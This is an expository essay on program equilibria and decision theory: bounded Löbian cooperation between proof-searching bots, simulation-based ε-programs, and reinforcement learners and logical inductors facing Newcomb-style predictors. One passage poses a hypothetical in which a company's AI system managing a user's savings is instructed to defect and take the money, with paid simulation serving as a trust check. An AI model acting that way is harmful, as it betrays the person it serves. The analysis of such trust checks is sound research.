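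S proves Con(n) for each particular n. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, where ε is some fixed number greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues say it is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough, and they call this question the bounded consistency problem.

If DUPOC finds a proof, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. Raising k for both programs may not help, because it also raises the n for which DUPOC needs to prove Con(n). If a proof of Con(n) takes 3n symbols, for example, DUPOC needs a proof of about 3,000,000 symbols when k = 1,000,000 and about 30,000,000 when k = 10,000,000. But if the proof takes n/3 symbols, DUPOC finds it in both cases.

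In Newcomb's problem, consider an agent that searches S for a contradiction up to length k, two-boxes if it finds one and one-boxes otherwise. S is consistent, so the agent one-boxes. A predictor that runs the agent finds that it one-boxes and fills the box. A predictor that fills the box only if it proves one-boxing within k symbols has to prove Con(k) in about k symbols. Until someone solves the bounded consistency problem, we don't know whether the agent gets $1,000,000 or nothing with this second predictor.

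### Sixty-nine pairings decided and nine left open

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which make 78 pairings, counting each program's match against itself. For large k, they determined the outcome of 69 pairings. They proved conditional results for the other nine, in which the outcome depends on whether a particular proof fits within the limit. If the proof fits, S also proves its own consistency up to about k in about k symbols.

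All of this has been checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, while humans designed the definitions and theorem statements. About 96,000 lines show that S can verify its own proofs with reasonable resources, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires. Readers who trust Lean and its library of logic need to check only ten basic definitions and the theorem statements.

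All nine undecided pairings involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, which both need a proof before they cooperate. In each case, if the required proofs are too long, the opponent cooperates, but DUPOC or CIMCIC can't find the proof it needs and defects.

One of these opponents, DBot, runs its own opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what that opponent did. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, because S has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. DBot only has to run DUPOC's search to the end to get this result. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove that its own search would fail against DefectBot, and it is unknown whether such a proof fits within k symbols.

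CUPOD against CIMCIC, another problem that Critch and colleagues left open, has three possible outcomes:

- If CIMCIC can prove within k symbols that its cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC can't prove this but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither finds its proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the problem to these three outcomes. The new result connects each proof to the bounded consistency problem but doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

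The open question has only a modest effect on which programs succeed in a population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with above-average payoffs became more common. The two undecided pairings were DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against a similar program called EBot. When the researchers assumed the required proofs were too long, all 1,000 starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they assumed the proofs fit, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

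### Giving one program a higher limit

In all these pairings, both programs have the same limit k. If DUPOC's limit is instead K = 1000^k, its search is long enough to include a transcript of everything CupodTrollBot(k) does. DUPOC then finds a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, so both cooperate, and the bounded consistency problem no longer matters.

A limit this high also changes the outcome against CUPOD(k), again for large k:

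1. Suppose CUPOD(k) finds a proof that DUPOC(K) defects. This proof shows that S has no proof of length at most K that CUPOD(k) cooperates.
2. An inconsistent S would have such a proof. So with a few more lines, S can prove Con(n) for an n close to K.
3. The proof of Con(n) is not much longer than k. But by Friedman and Pudlák's result, it needs at least n^ε symbols, which grows exponentially with k. For large k, this is impossible.
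4. CUPOD's search therefore fails, and it cooperates.
5. DUPOC's search covers a transcript of CUPOD's failed search, so DUPOC finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and cooperates too.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because transposition turns DUPOC into CUPOD with the same limit. With equal limits, DUPOC defects and gets 3 points, the highest payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. With a much higher limit, DUPOC finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates, so it cooperates too and gets 2 points, while CUPOD's payoff rises from 0 to 2.

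### PrudentBot

The same difficulty appears without any limits on proof length. Unlike FairBot, the unlimited version of DUPOC, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues achieved this by making it require two proofs before it cooperates:

```
PrudentBot against an opponent X:
    if PA has a proof of "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 has a proof of "X defects against DefectBot":
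        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test, because it cooperates with DefectBot too.

FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but only because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. PA can't prove that this search fails, since if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof and cooperate. PA+1 can prove it:

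1. PA proves that DefectBot defects.
2. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent.
3. PA is consistent, by the additional axiom of PA+1.
4. FairBot's search therefore fails, and it defects against DefectBot.

PA can't prove line 4, but this argument can be formalized in PA, so PA can prove that PA+1 proves line 4. PA can therefore prove that FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test. The remaining conditions are circular in the same way as those between two FairBots, so FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate.

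PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, but only because its second test uses a stronger system than its first. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would need a PA proof that its copy defects against DefectBot. The copy defects because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. The two copies would therefore defect against each other.

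Some facts about PrudentBot can be proved only in a still stronger system. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires showing that PA+1 does not prove the false sentence that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues do this in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. They also note that using a stronger system in PrudentBot's second test would let it cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable.

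Critch and colleagues asked whether there is a version of PrudentBot with limited searches. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that uses S and the same limit k for both tests, and worked out how it plays against 14 programs, including itself. If the proofs that searches fail are too long for the limit, it defects against all 14 when k is large. If they fit within the limit, it cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC, EBot and itself. Until the bounded consistency problem is solved, we can't tell whether this PrudentBot ever cooperates with any of the 14.

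Barasz and colleagues had expected limited versions of their programs to work "with the right parameters". A much higher limit for the second test is enough to make two copies of PrudentBot cooperate. Suppose the first test searches up to k, and the second up to K = 1000^k, which the code gives as a formula so that it stays short. S can then prove, by considering two cases, that a copy of PrudentBot passes the second test:

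- If S has no proof of length at most k that DefectBot cooperates, the copy defects against DefectBot. A transcript of its failed search proves this, and for large k the transcript is shorter than K.
- If S does have such a proof, S is inconsistent. It then has a proof of every sentence, and its proof that the copy defects against DefectBot is only slightly longer than k.

In both cases, the second test finds a proof. S doesn't have to prove which case holds, so it doesn't have to prove its own consistency, and the argument takes only a few lines for any k. A proof of length at most k that the two copies cooperate would therefore make them cooperate, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, they cooperate for every sufficiently large k.

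## Predictor and agent that each run the other

A proof search with a length limit always ends, but two programs that run each other may never do so. In the simplest case, each returns whatever the other returns:

```
P():   return A()
A():   return P()
```

When the predictor and the agent each run the other, every call starts another and neither program ever returns an answer, even though it would be consistent for both to return 1 or for both to return 2. Two provers can avoid this, because proving something about the other program's search doesn't require running it.

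A step limit stops the loop. Suppose P runs A for at most N steps, A runs P for at most M steps, and each returns a default answer of 2 if the other doesn't finish in time. Some program in the chain eventually times out and returns 2, and the others either copy this answer or time out too. The box is therefore empty and the agent gets $1,000, however large N and M are. If both defaults were 1, the agent would get $1,000,000. If the defaults differ and one limit is far below the other, the program with the lower limit times out first, and the other has enough steps left to copy its default.

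Programs that copy each other's actions end up taking a default action. But two copies of DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, both cooperate when their limit on proof length is high.

### An agent that defies the prediction

Philosophers discussed a similar problem in the 1960s, with an agent that works out the prediction in order to do the opposite:

```
A():
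    if P() = 1:   return 2
    otherwise:    return 1
```

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called a person who behaves like this "contrapredictive". The person gains something by surprising the predictor, and this gain is larger than the difference in value between their best and worst options. If the options are worth $10 and $4, for example, a bonus of $7 for surprising the predictor is enough. The person also knows all the predictor's data and has time to work out what follows from them. Scriven argues that the predictor then can't infer the choice:

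1. Suppose the data imply that the person will choose a particular option.
2. The person has the same data, so they can work out that the predictor expects this option.
3. They choose a different one.
4. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

The person could also choose at random, but with n options the predictor would still guess correctly one time in n. The person can avoid even these correct guesses by copying the predictor's calculation, as long as the calculation produces a prediction.

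Scriven thought the argument applied equally to computers, and that it refuted the idea that a deterministic system must be predictable in principle. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, compares the problem to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will halt, and then does the opposite.

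### Whether both sides can finish

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument relied on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the person can both have enough time. The predictor must have enough time to finish its prediction, since running out of time would not show that the person is unpredictable in principle. The person must have enough time to repeat the prediction. But how much time each needs depends on how much the other uses.

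Suppose the person can carry out a billion steps of calculation. A predictor needs more steps than that to simulate the person to the end, so the person can't finish simulating the predictor. They run out of steps and choose in some other way, and the predictor's simulation shows that choice. If the person can carry out more steps than the predictor, the predictor runs out first and can only guess.

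Lewis and Richardson think this is easy to miss because two weaker claims are true. For any person, some predictor has enough time to predict them, and for any predictor, some person has enough time to defy it. It doesn't follow that any predictor and person both have enough time against each other. Anticipating the defiance and reversing its answer doesn't help the predictor either, because a person with time to repeat the whole calculation will repeat the reversal too.

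One side needs only slightly more time than the other to simulate it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives the example of a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps to simulate any program that runs for n² steps.

Lewis and Richardson argue that giving the person unlimited time would not rescue Scriven's argument, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, but Lewis and Richardson have already found no reason to think that both can. So neither would ever stop, like the two programs that copy each other.

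Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, object that the predictor's failure doesn't depend on how fast it calculates. In their version, the predictor must print 0 or 1 at a fixed time, and the agent sees the printout before it acts. If the agent always does the opposite, the printout will be wrong however much computing power the predictor has. If the predictor prints 0 because it can't find a correct answer, everyone, including the predictor, then knows that the agent will choose 1. But if it printed 1, the agent would choose 0. An observer outside the world could predict all this correctly, because the agent would never see that observer's prediction.

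This settles the case in which the agent sees the prediction. When the agent has to calculate the prediction, Rummens and Cuypers accept that the result may depend on whether the agent or the predictor is faster, and they ensure that the predictor fails by assuming a faster agent. Lewis and Richardson had already accepted that every predictor has some agent it can't predict. In Newcomb's problem the box is opaque, so an agent that wants to defy the prediction has to calculate it first.

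Rummens and Cuypers also consider a "fatalist" agent, which does whatever the predictor says it will do. The predictor can't be wrong about this agent, since the agent will fulfill either prediction. But the predictor can't choose between predictions by running the agent, because the agent needs the prediction before it can act.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to end the regress. His program for the prisoner's dilemma usually copies its opponent, but sometimes cooperates without looking:

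```
ε-program against an opponent X:
    with probability ε:   cooperate
    otherwise:            run X against this program
                          and do whatever X does
```

When two ε-programs play each other, each simulated program also cooperates at once with probability ε, so the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates, the program that ran it copies its move, and so on up to the top. Both players therefore cooperate, whatever random numbers they draw.

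With ε = 0.05, the chance of stopping after exactly n simulations is 0.05 × 0.95^n:

| Simulations before the chain stops | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 4.75% |
| 2 | 4.51% |
| 10 | 2.99% |
| 50 | 0.38% |
| More than 100 | 0.56% in total |

The chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 when ε is 0.05 and 999 when ε is 0.001.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and each program further out copies the move from the round before. The players move only once, but the simulations give them a history to respond to.

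Against a program that always defects, the ε-program cooperates 5 percent of the time and otherwise sees the defection and copies it. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the defector receives

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 points,

and the ε-program receives 0.95. The defector would have received 2 points by cooperating.

An opponent could also cooperate with some probability q. The simulated opponent gets the same input as the real one, so it cooperates with probability q too. The ε-program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected payoff is

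1 + 2 × (ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, this is highest when q = 1, so an opponent does best by always cooperating. Two ε-programs are then in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program that halts. If ε is above 1/2, the ε-program cooperates so often regardless of what its opponent does that the opponent does better by defecting.

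A predictor and an agent can both use this method in Newcomb's problem. With probability 0.05, the predictor fills the box without running the agent. Otherwise, it runs the agent and fills the box if the agent one-boxes. With the same probability, the agent one-boxes without running the predictor. Otherwise, it runs the predictor and one-boxes if the predictor fills the box. The agent always gets $1,000,000. An agent that always takes both boxes would get $51,000 on average, because the box would be full 5 percent of the time.

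The action that each program takes when it doesn't run the other matters as much here as the defaults did with step limits. Suppose the predictor still fills the box when it doesn't run the agent, but the agent two-boxes when it doesn't run the predictor. The result of each simulation then depends on which program ends the chain of simulations. The box is full 51 percent of the time and the agent one-boxes 49 percent of the time. Because the predictor's simulation and the agent's real run draw separate random numbers, the prediction is right only about half the time. The agent gets about $513,000 on average.

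### Three or more players

The ε-program runs only one opponent. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show why the method is difficult to extend to more players. With three players, a program that doesn't stop has to run two others, so each simulation leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.05, that is 1.9, so the tenth level has about 610 simulations on average, and the process has a 5.3 percent chance of ever ending. It is sure to end if ε is at least 1/2, but then the programs cooperate without running the others at least half the time.

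A program could avoid this by choosing one opponent at random to simulate, but it may then lack information it needs. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3 points, or defect, which gives only the defector 8 points. Player 1 can transfer 3 points from one of them to the other. If player 2 defects, player 1 should punish player 2. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell which player to punish, because player 2 may have been responding to an earlier defection by player 3.

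Cooper and colleagues propose a solution in which the program sets the depth of its simulations in advance. It reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. For example, with ε = 0.05 and the sequence 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, the count is 3. The program then simulates all three players, including itself, first with the first three numbers removed, then with the first two removed, and then with only the first removed. The simulated programs have counts of 0, 1 and 2. A program with a count of 0 acts without running anything, so the process always ends.

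The simulations give the program a history of three rounds, from which it can determine who defected first. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, because its own random numbers don't reveal how many rounds follow.

Many of the simulations are duplicates. With three players and a count of 19, running each simulation separately would take about 275 billion program runs, though only 57 are distinct. If the programs don't reuse results, their average running time is infinite when ε is small, even though they halt with probability 1. Storing each program's results makes the average finite, and it then grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

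### What shared random numbers make possible

The programs can do more if they all read the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that they can then sustain almost any outcome that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. Tennenholtz proved a similar result in 2004 for programs that compare each other's source code.

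Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing.
- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. A single lawyer can't stop a defector.

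With shared random numbers, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because two of them can always limit the third to a payoff of 9 by hiring lawyers. If each program has its own random numbers, pirate 1 can gain by submitting a program that defects with probability 3/4. This program bases its decision on a random number that stays the same in every round of another pirate's simulation, so pirates 2 and 3 each see it either cooperate in every round or defect in every round.

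Pirate 2 sees pirate 1 cooperate a quarter of the time and then cooperates too, because an honest pirate 1 would also cooperate. The same is true of pirate 3, who draws different random numbers. If each hires a lawyer whenever they see a defection, both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 gold pieces on average. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 gets about 10.66, still more than 10.

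With shared random numbers, pirates 2 and 3 would both see what pirate 1 actually does. Cooper and colleagues show that without shared random numbers, even a more general kind of simulating program can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain is still unknown.

Shared random numbers aren't needed if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions. The earlier game with players 1, 2 and 3 has this form. A player who defects gains 5 points, but loses 3 to player 1's punishment and another 3 because the remaining player also defects. Each punisher notices the defection unless the punisher acts without looking, which happens with probability ε. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

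5 ≤ 6 × (1 − ε),

so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/6.

*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* also extends Oesterheld's programs to games with more than two players where cooperating may require knowing the other players' private information.

### Paying to run the other player

No regress arises if only one player can simulate the other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games of this kind in which simulation costs money. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the player who simulates has something to gain or lose.

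In their main example, Alice decides whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If Bobble has instructed the system to cooperate, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice declines, neither gains anything. In every equilibrium without simulation, Bobble probably intends to defect and Alice declines.

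Bobble then shares part of the system's code, and Alice can pay $7,000 to run it and find out what it will do. The system can't respond to being simulated. In a new equilibrium, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Neither can do better by changing their behaviour:

- If Alice simulates, she gets 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 on average.
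- If she trusts Bobble without checking, she gets 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, which is also $16,250.
- If Bobble cooperates, it gets $25,000.
- If Bobble defects, it gets $150,000 when Alice doesn't check and nothing when she does, or $25,000 on average.

Both are better off than when Alice declines, although declining is also an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 at any cost between $0 and $20,000, but Bobble defects less often when simulation is cheaper. At a cost of $1,000, Bobble defects only 1 percent of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. Above $20,000, simulation isn't worth the cost.

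Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. In other games it can do harm. It benefits only the simulating player in zero-sum games, and it can benefit only the simulated player in others, such as the number-writing game. If cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private, simulation may leave both players worse off.

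### What running saves and what it costs

A program that runs its opponent doesn't need axioms. Cooper and colleagues also consider simulation more practical when the opponent is something like a large neural network, because proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. Against a copy of itself, the ε-program needs far fewer steps than a blind proof search.

In return, the ε-program needs a source of random numbers, and unlike a DUPOC with sound axioms, it sometimes cooperates with a program that defects against it. Making ε smaller reduces the resulting losses but makes the simulations longer. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that an opponent with a limited computing budget can run out of time against the ε-program. The ε-program can also run forever if its opponent never halts.

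Like FairBot, the ε-program cooperates with CooperateBot. In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this and whether programs that simulate can work with programs that search for proofs.

Bounded Löbian cooperation suggests that they can. Suppose DUPOC(k) looks for a proof that the ε-program cooperates with it no matter which random numbers the ε-program draws.

1. Suppose there is such a proof of length at most k.
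2. DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
3. The ε-program either cooperates without looking or runs DUPOC, sees it cooperate and copies it.
4. The ε-program therefore cooperates whatever random numbers it draws.
5. This argument works for every k, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, line 4 is true for every sufficiently large k.

The ε-program sometimes copies DUPOC, so DUPOC must cooperate as well. But whenever the ε-program checks what DUPOC does, it has to run DUPOC's entire proof search, while DUPOC needs only a short proof about the ε-program and never has to run that program.

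## Learning agents facing the two kinds of predictor

A predictor that runs an agent's exact code can still mispredict the agent if the code makes random choices, because the two runs may draw different random numbers. An agent that learns from experience tries actions at random to find out what rewards they bring, so what it learns depends on whether the predictor correctly predicts these trials.

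### Repeated Newcomb with two running predictors

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study value-based reinforcement learners. These agents estimate the reward from each action, update their estimates after every round, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy learner takes that action with probability 1 − ε and tries another one the rest of the time. An agent's policy is its probability of choosing each action.

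Suppose an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor that runs the learner's program before each round. If the predictor also copies the state of the learner's random number generator, its run produces the same choice as the learner, even when that choice is random. One-boxing then always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,000, so the learner has to try each action only once to see which is better. It then one-boxes in 90 percent of rounds and earns an average of $900,100 a round.

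A second predictor runs the same program with fresh random numbers. Its prediction then has the same probabilities as the agent's choice but is independent of it:

| Learner's current policy | Box is full | One-boxing pays on average | Two-boxing pays on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box 90% of the time | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| One-box 50% of the time | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| One-box 10% of the time | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

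Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the learner's policy, so the learner shifts towards it. It ends up one-boxing only in its random trials and earns $100,900 a round, while a program that always one-boxed would earn $1,000,000.

A learner can come to favor two-boxing even when the second predictor is accurate. If the learner one-boxed 99.9 percent of the time, the prediction would be right in 99.8 percent of rounds. But whenever the learner tried two-boxing, the box would almost certainly be full, and the learner would collect $1,001,000.

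With these payoffs, the learner would take a long time to notice the difference. When the box is full 90 percent of the time, the payoff of a single round typically varies by about $300,000, so the learner must two-box about 90,000 times before the random error in its average payoff falls to $1,000. If it two-boxes in one round out of ten, that takes about 900,000 rounds. Bell and colleagues use payoffs of 10 for the opaque box and 5 for the transparent one, and a learner can detect a difference of that size after a few trials.

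In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself, as the first predictor does. Bell and colleagues point out that these versions are ordinary Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which a payoff depends on the agent's action and not on how likely the agent was to take it. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learners chose the action with the highest expected payoff in a version of Newcomb's problem.

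Bell and colleagues consider the second predictor more realistic for software, because a program can choose at least pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. They give the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so driving carefully appears to work well. Once the car always drives carefully and other drivers know it, they start cutting it off.

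### Policies that a learner can settle on

The behaviour of the second learner follows from a general theorem. Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected payoff of all the available actions, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy if the learner meets two conditions. Its probability of taking an action it estimates to be best, or very nearly best, must approach 1, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. Common learning rules meet the second condition as long as the learner never stops exploring and the predictor's response changes smoothly with the policy.

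1. Suppose the learner's policy converges.
2. The average payoff of each action then converges too, and the learner's estimates converge to these averages.
3. If the policy still took an action that was worse than another one, the learner's estimates would eventually show this.
4. The learner would then take the worse action less and less often, so its policy would not have converged to one that takes it.

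In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, taking both boxes pays more than taking one under every policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both. However long it plays, the learner can't settle on the best policy, which is to always take one box.

A learner that stops exploring can avoid this result. If it happens to favour one-boxing and never tries two-boxing again, it has no evidence that two-boxing would pay more, and it keeps collecting $1,000,000. The theorem then requires only that the actions it still takes have equal payoffs, which is always true when it takes only one.

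Some philosophers hold that a decision is rational only if it is ratifiable in roughly this sense, so they would not count the learner's two-boxing as a failure. But a problem can have more than one ratifiable policy. Suppose two players each choose *a* or *b*, and each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the other player samples from the learner's own policy, always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. The theorem therefore allows the learner to settle on *b* and get 1 when it could have got 2.

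### A learner that never settles

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever payoffs change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Their example is Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper (1976). The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already chosen which city to visit tomorrow by predicting the agent's policy. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't.

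1. Suppose an ε-greedy learner currently favours Damascus and stays there 90 percent of the time.
2. Death then goes to Damascus 90 percent of the time, so staying pays 1 on average and fleeing pays 9.
3. The learner's estimates come to reflect this, and it starts to favour Aleppo.
4. Death now goes to Aleppo 90 percent of the time, and the learner has the same reason to switch back.

The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and gives an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner never gives the cities equal probability, because it always favours the one that currently looks better. When it chooses one city with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, its average reward is 1.8, and this falls as it explores less.

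Softmax learners, another common type, base their probabilities on how far apart their estimates are, so they can mix evenly. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, the best policy is to flee with probability 2/3. Softmax learners reliably found this policy in simulations if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

Softmax fails on other problems, including one with three actions that Bell and colleagues constructed. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a learner close to that policy learns to move away from it. They prove that softmax almost surely never converges there. They also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses with the same probabilities as the learner, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. A learner that always chose rock would always draw. But one that mostly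 chooses rock learns that paper beats it, switches to paper, then learns that scissors beats paper, and so on. In their simulations, the learners kept cycling and stayed with each choice for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners never converge.

All these learners assign values to actions. A learner that assigned values to whole policies would learn that always one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and always two-boxing pays $1,000, even with the second predictor. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but say it isn't clear how practical it would be.

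### Exploration by an agent built on a logical inductor

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced logical inductors, which are also learners. An agent built on one faces a sequence of decision problems, one for each day n, and the inductor uses the results of earlier days to improve its estimates of how much reward each action brings if the agent takes it.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) shows how a logical-inductor agent can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one of the traders who set the inductor's prices starts with most of the money and bets that if the agent takes the $10 bill, it will get nothing. The agent relies on the resulting price and takes the $5, just as it would if it had found a spurious proof that taking the $10 bill pays nothing. Because the agent didn't take the $10 bill,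 the bet is called off and the trader keeps the money for the next day. The trader can repeat this forever, since nobody ever sees what the $10 bill pays.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes an action whenever the inductor's probability for it falls below ε. The trader then loses money, the estimates improve, and the agent takes the $10 bill on all but at most about a fraction ε of the days. The agent's program determines when it explores, but the inductor can't yet predict when that will be. Exploration can be dangerous for an agent with many decisions, because some of the actions it tries may be disastrous.

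Garrabrant considers a different drawback more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and the two can have different results. He illustrates this with a form of Newcomb's problem. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability that its own inductor gives that day to its taking the $5:

| Inductor's probability that the agent takes the $5 | Agent gets for the $5 | Agent gets for the $10 |
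|---|---|---|
| 99% | $104 | $109 |
| 1% | $6 | $11 |

Taking the $5 is like one-boxing. The agent can look up the probability before it acts, and that probability doesn't depend on whether it is about to explore. The agent therefore finds in every trial that taking the $10 pays $5 more. It learns to take the $10 almost every day and gets about $11, when it could have had about $104.

If a more powerful predictor runs the agent to the end, it also predicts the agent's exploratory choices. The agent then gets $105 when it tries the $5 and only $10 when it tries the $10, so it learns to take the $5.

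Garrabrant gives another example in the discussion of abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018). An agent chooses heads or tails and wins if a predictor chooses the same side. The predictor can predict the probability of each choice but not the choice itself, and it picks the side that the agent is less likely to choose. Always choosing heads and always choosing tails both lose every time. An agent that assumed a mixture's chance of winning must lie between those of the two pure choices would expect mixing to lose every time too, although tossing a fair coin wins half the time.

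### ASP without proofs

In the proof-based versions of ASP, the predictor has stronger axioms and the agent has more computing time. For logical inductors, only the computing time matters, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger formal systems. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski therefore gives both sides an inductor but lets the agent run its inductor for much longer, so the agent can work out the prediction exactly. The predictor has too little time to reproduce the agent's whole calculation, but it learns what the agent usually does.

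Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 times its probability of one-boxing into the opaque box, and the agent explores 1 percent of the time.

- If the agent usually one-boxes, the box holds about $990,000. On the days when the agent tries two-boxing, it gets about $991,000.
- If the agent usually two-boxes, the box holds about $10,000. On the days when it tries one-boxing, it gets $1,000 less than usual.

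The agent learns to take both boxes and gets about $11,000 a day. This predictor never runs the agent to the end, but it has the same effect as a predictor that runs a reinforcement learner with fresh random numbers. Both respond to the agent's usual behaviour but not to its choices in individual trials.

*Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post by Demski, concludes that exploration shows an agent only what happens when it takes an action *unpredictably*. In Newcomb's problem, it would be more useful to learn what happens when the agent takes an action predictably. But if the agent's own inductor can predict the exploration, it gives the other actions a probability near 0, and its estimates for them become unreliable again. So the exploration has to be predictable to the predictor but not to the agent's inductor.

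### Choosing a policy early

Demski's solution is to let the agent explore while its inductor has run for only a short time. The agent chooses a policy at this stage, which here means a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and takes the action the policy returns.

For example, suppose the agent can run its inductor for 1,000,000 steps and the predictor can run one for 10,000. The agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps.

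1. The agent estimates what each policy would pay, and occasionally tries one at random.
2. The predictor has enough time to repeat these 1,000 steps, so it knows which policy the agent has chosen, even if the agent is exploring.
3. If the policy is to one-box regardless of later findings, the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the policy is to take both boxes, the agent gets about $1,000.
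4. Over many days the inductor learns this, and the agent chooses the policy of one-boxing.
5. After 1,000,000 steps the agent knows exactly what is in the box, but its policy is to one-box anyway.

If the predictor instead fills the box whenever one-boxing is at least 95 percent likely, the agent can do slightly better. Its best policy is to one-box just over 95 percent of the time, which pays almost $1,000,050 on average.

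An agent that searches for proofs has trouble deciding early, because it would first have to prove that the predictor's stronger system makes no mistakes. An inductor can instead learn to trust the predictor from its record, so Demski thinks there is probably a period when the inductor already has sensible beliefs and the predictor can still predict what it will do.

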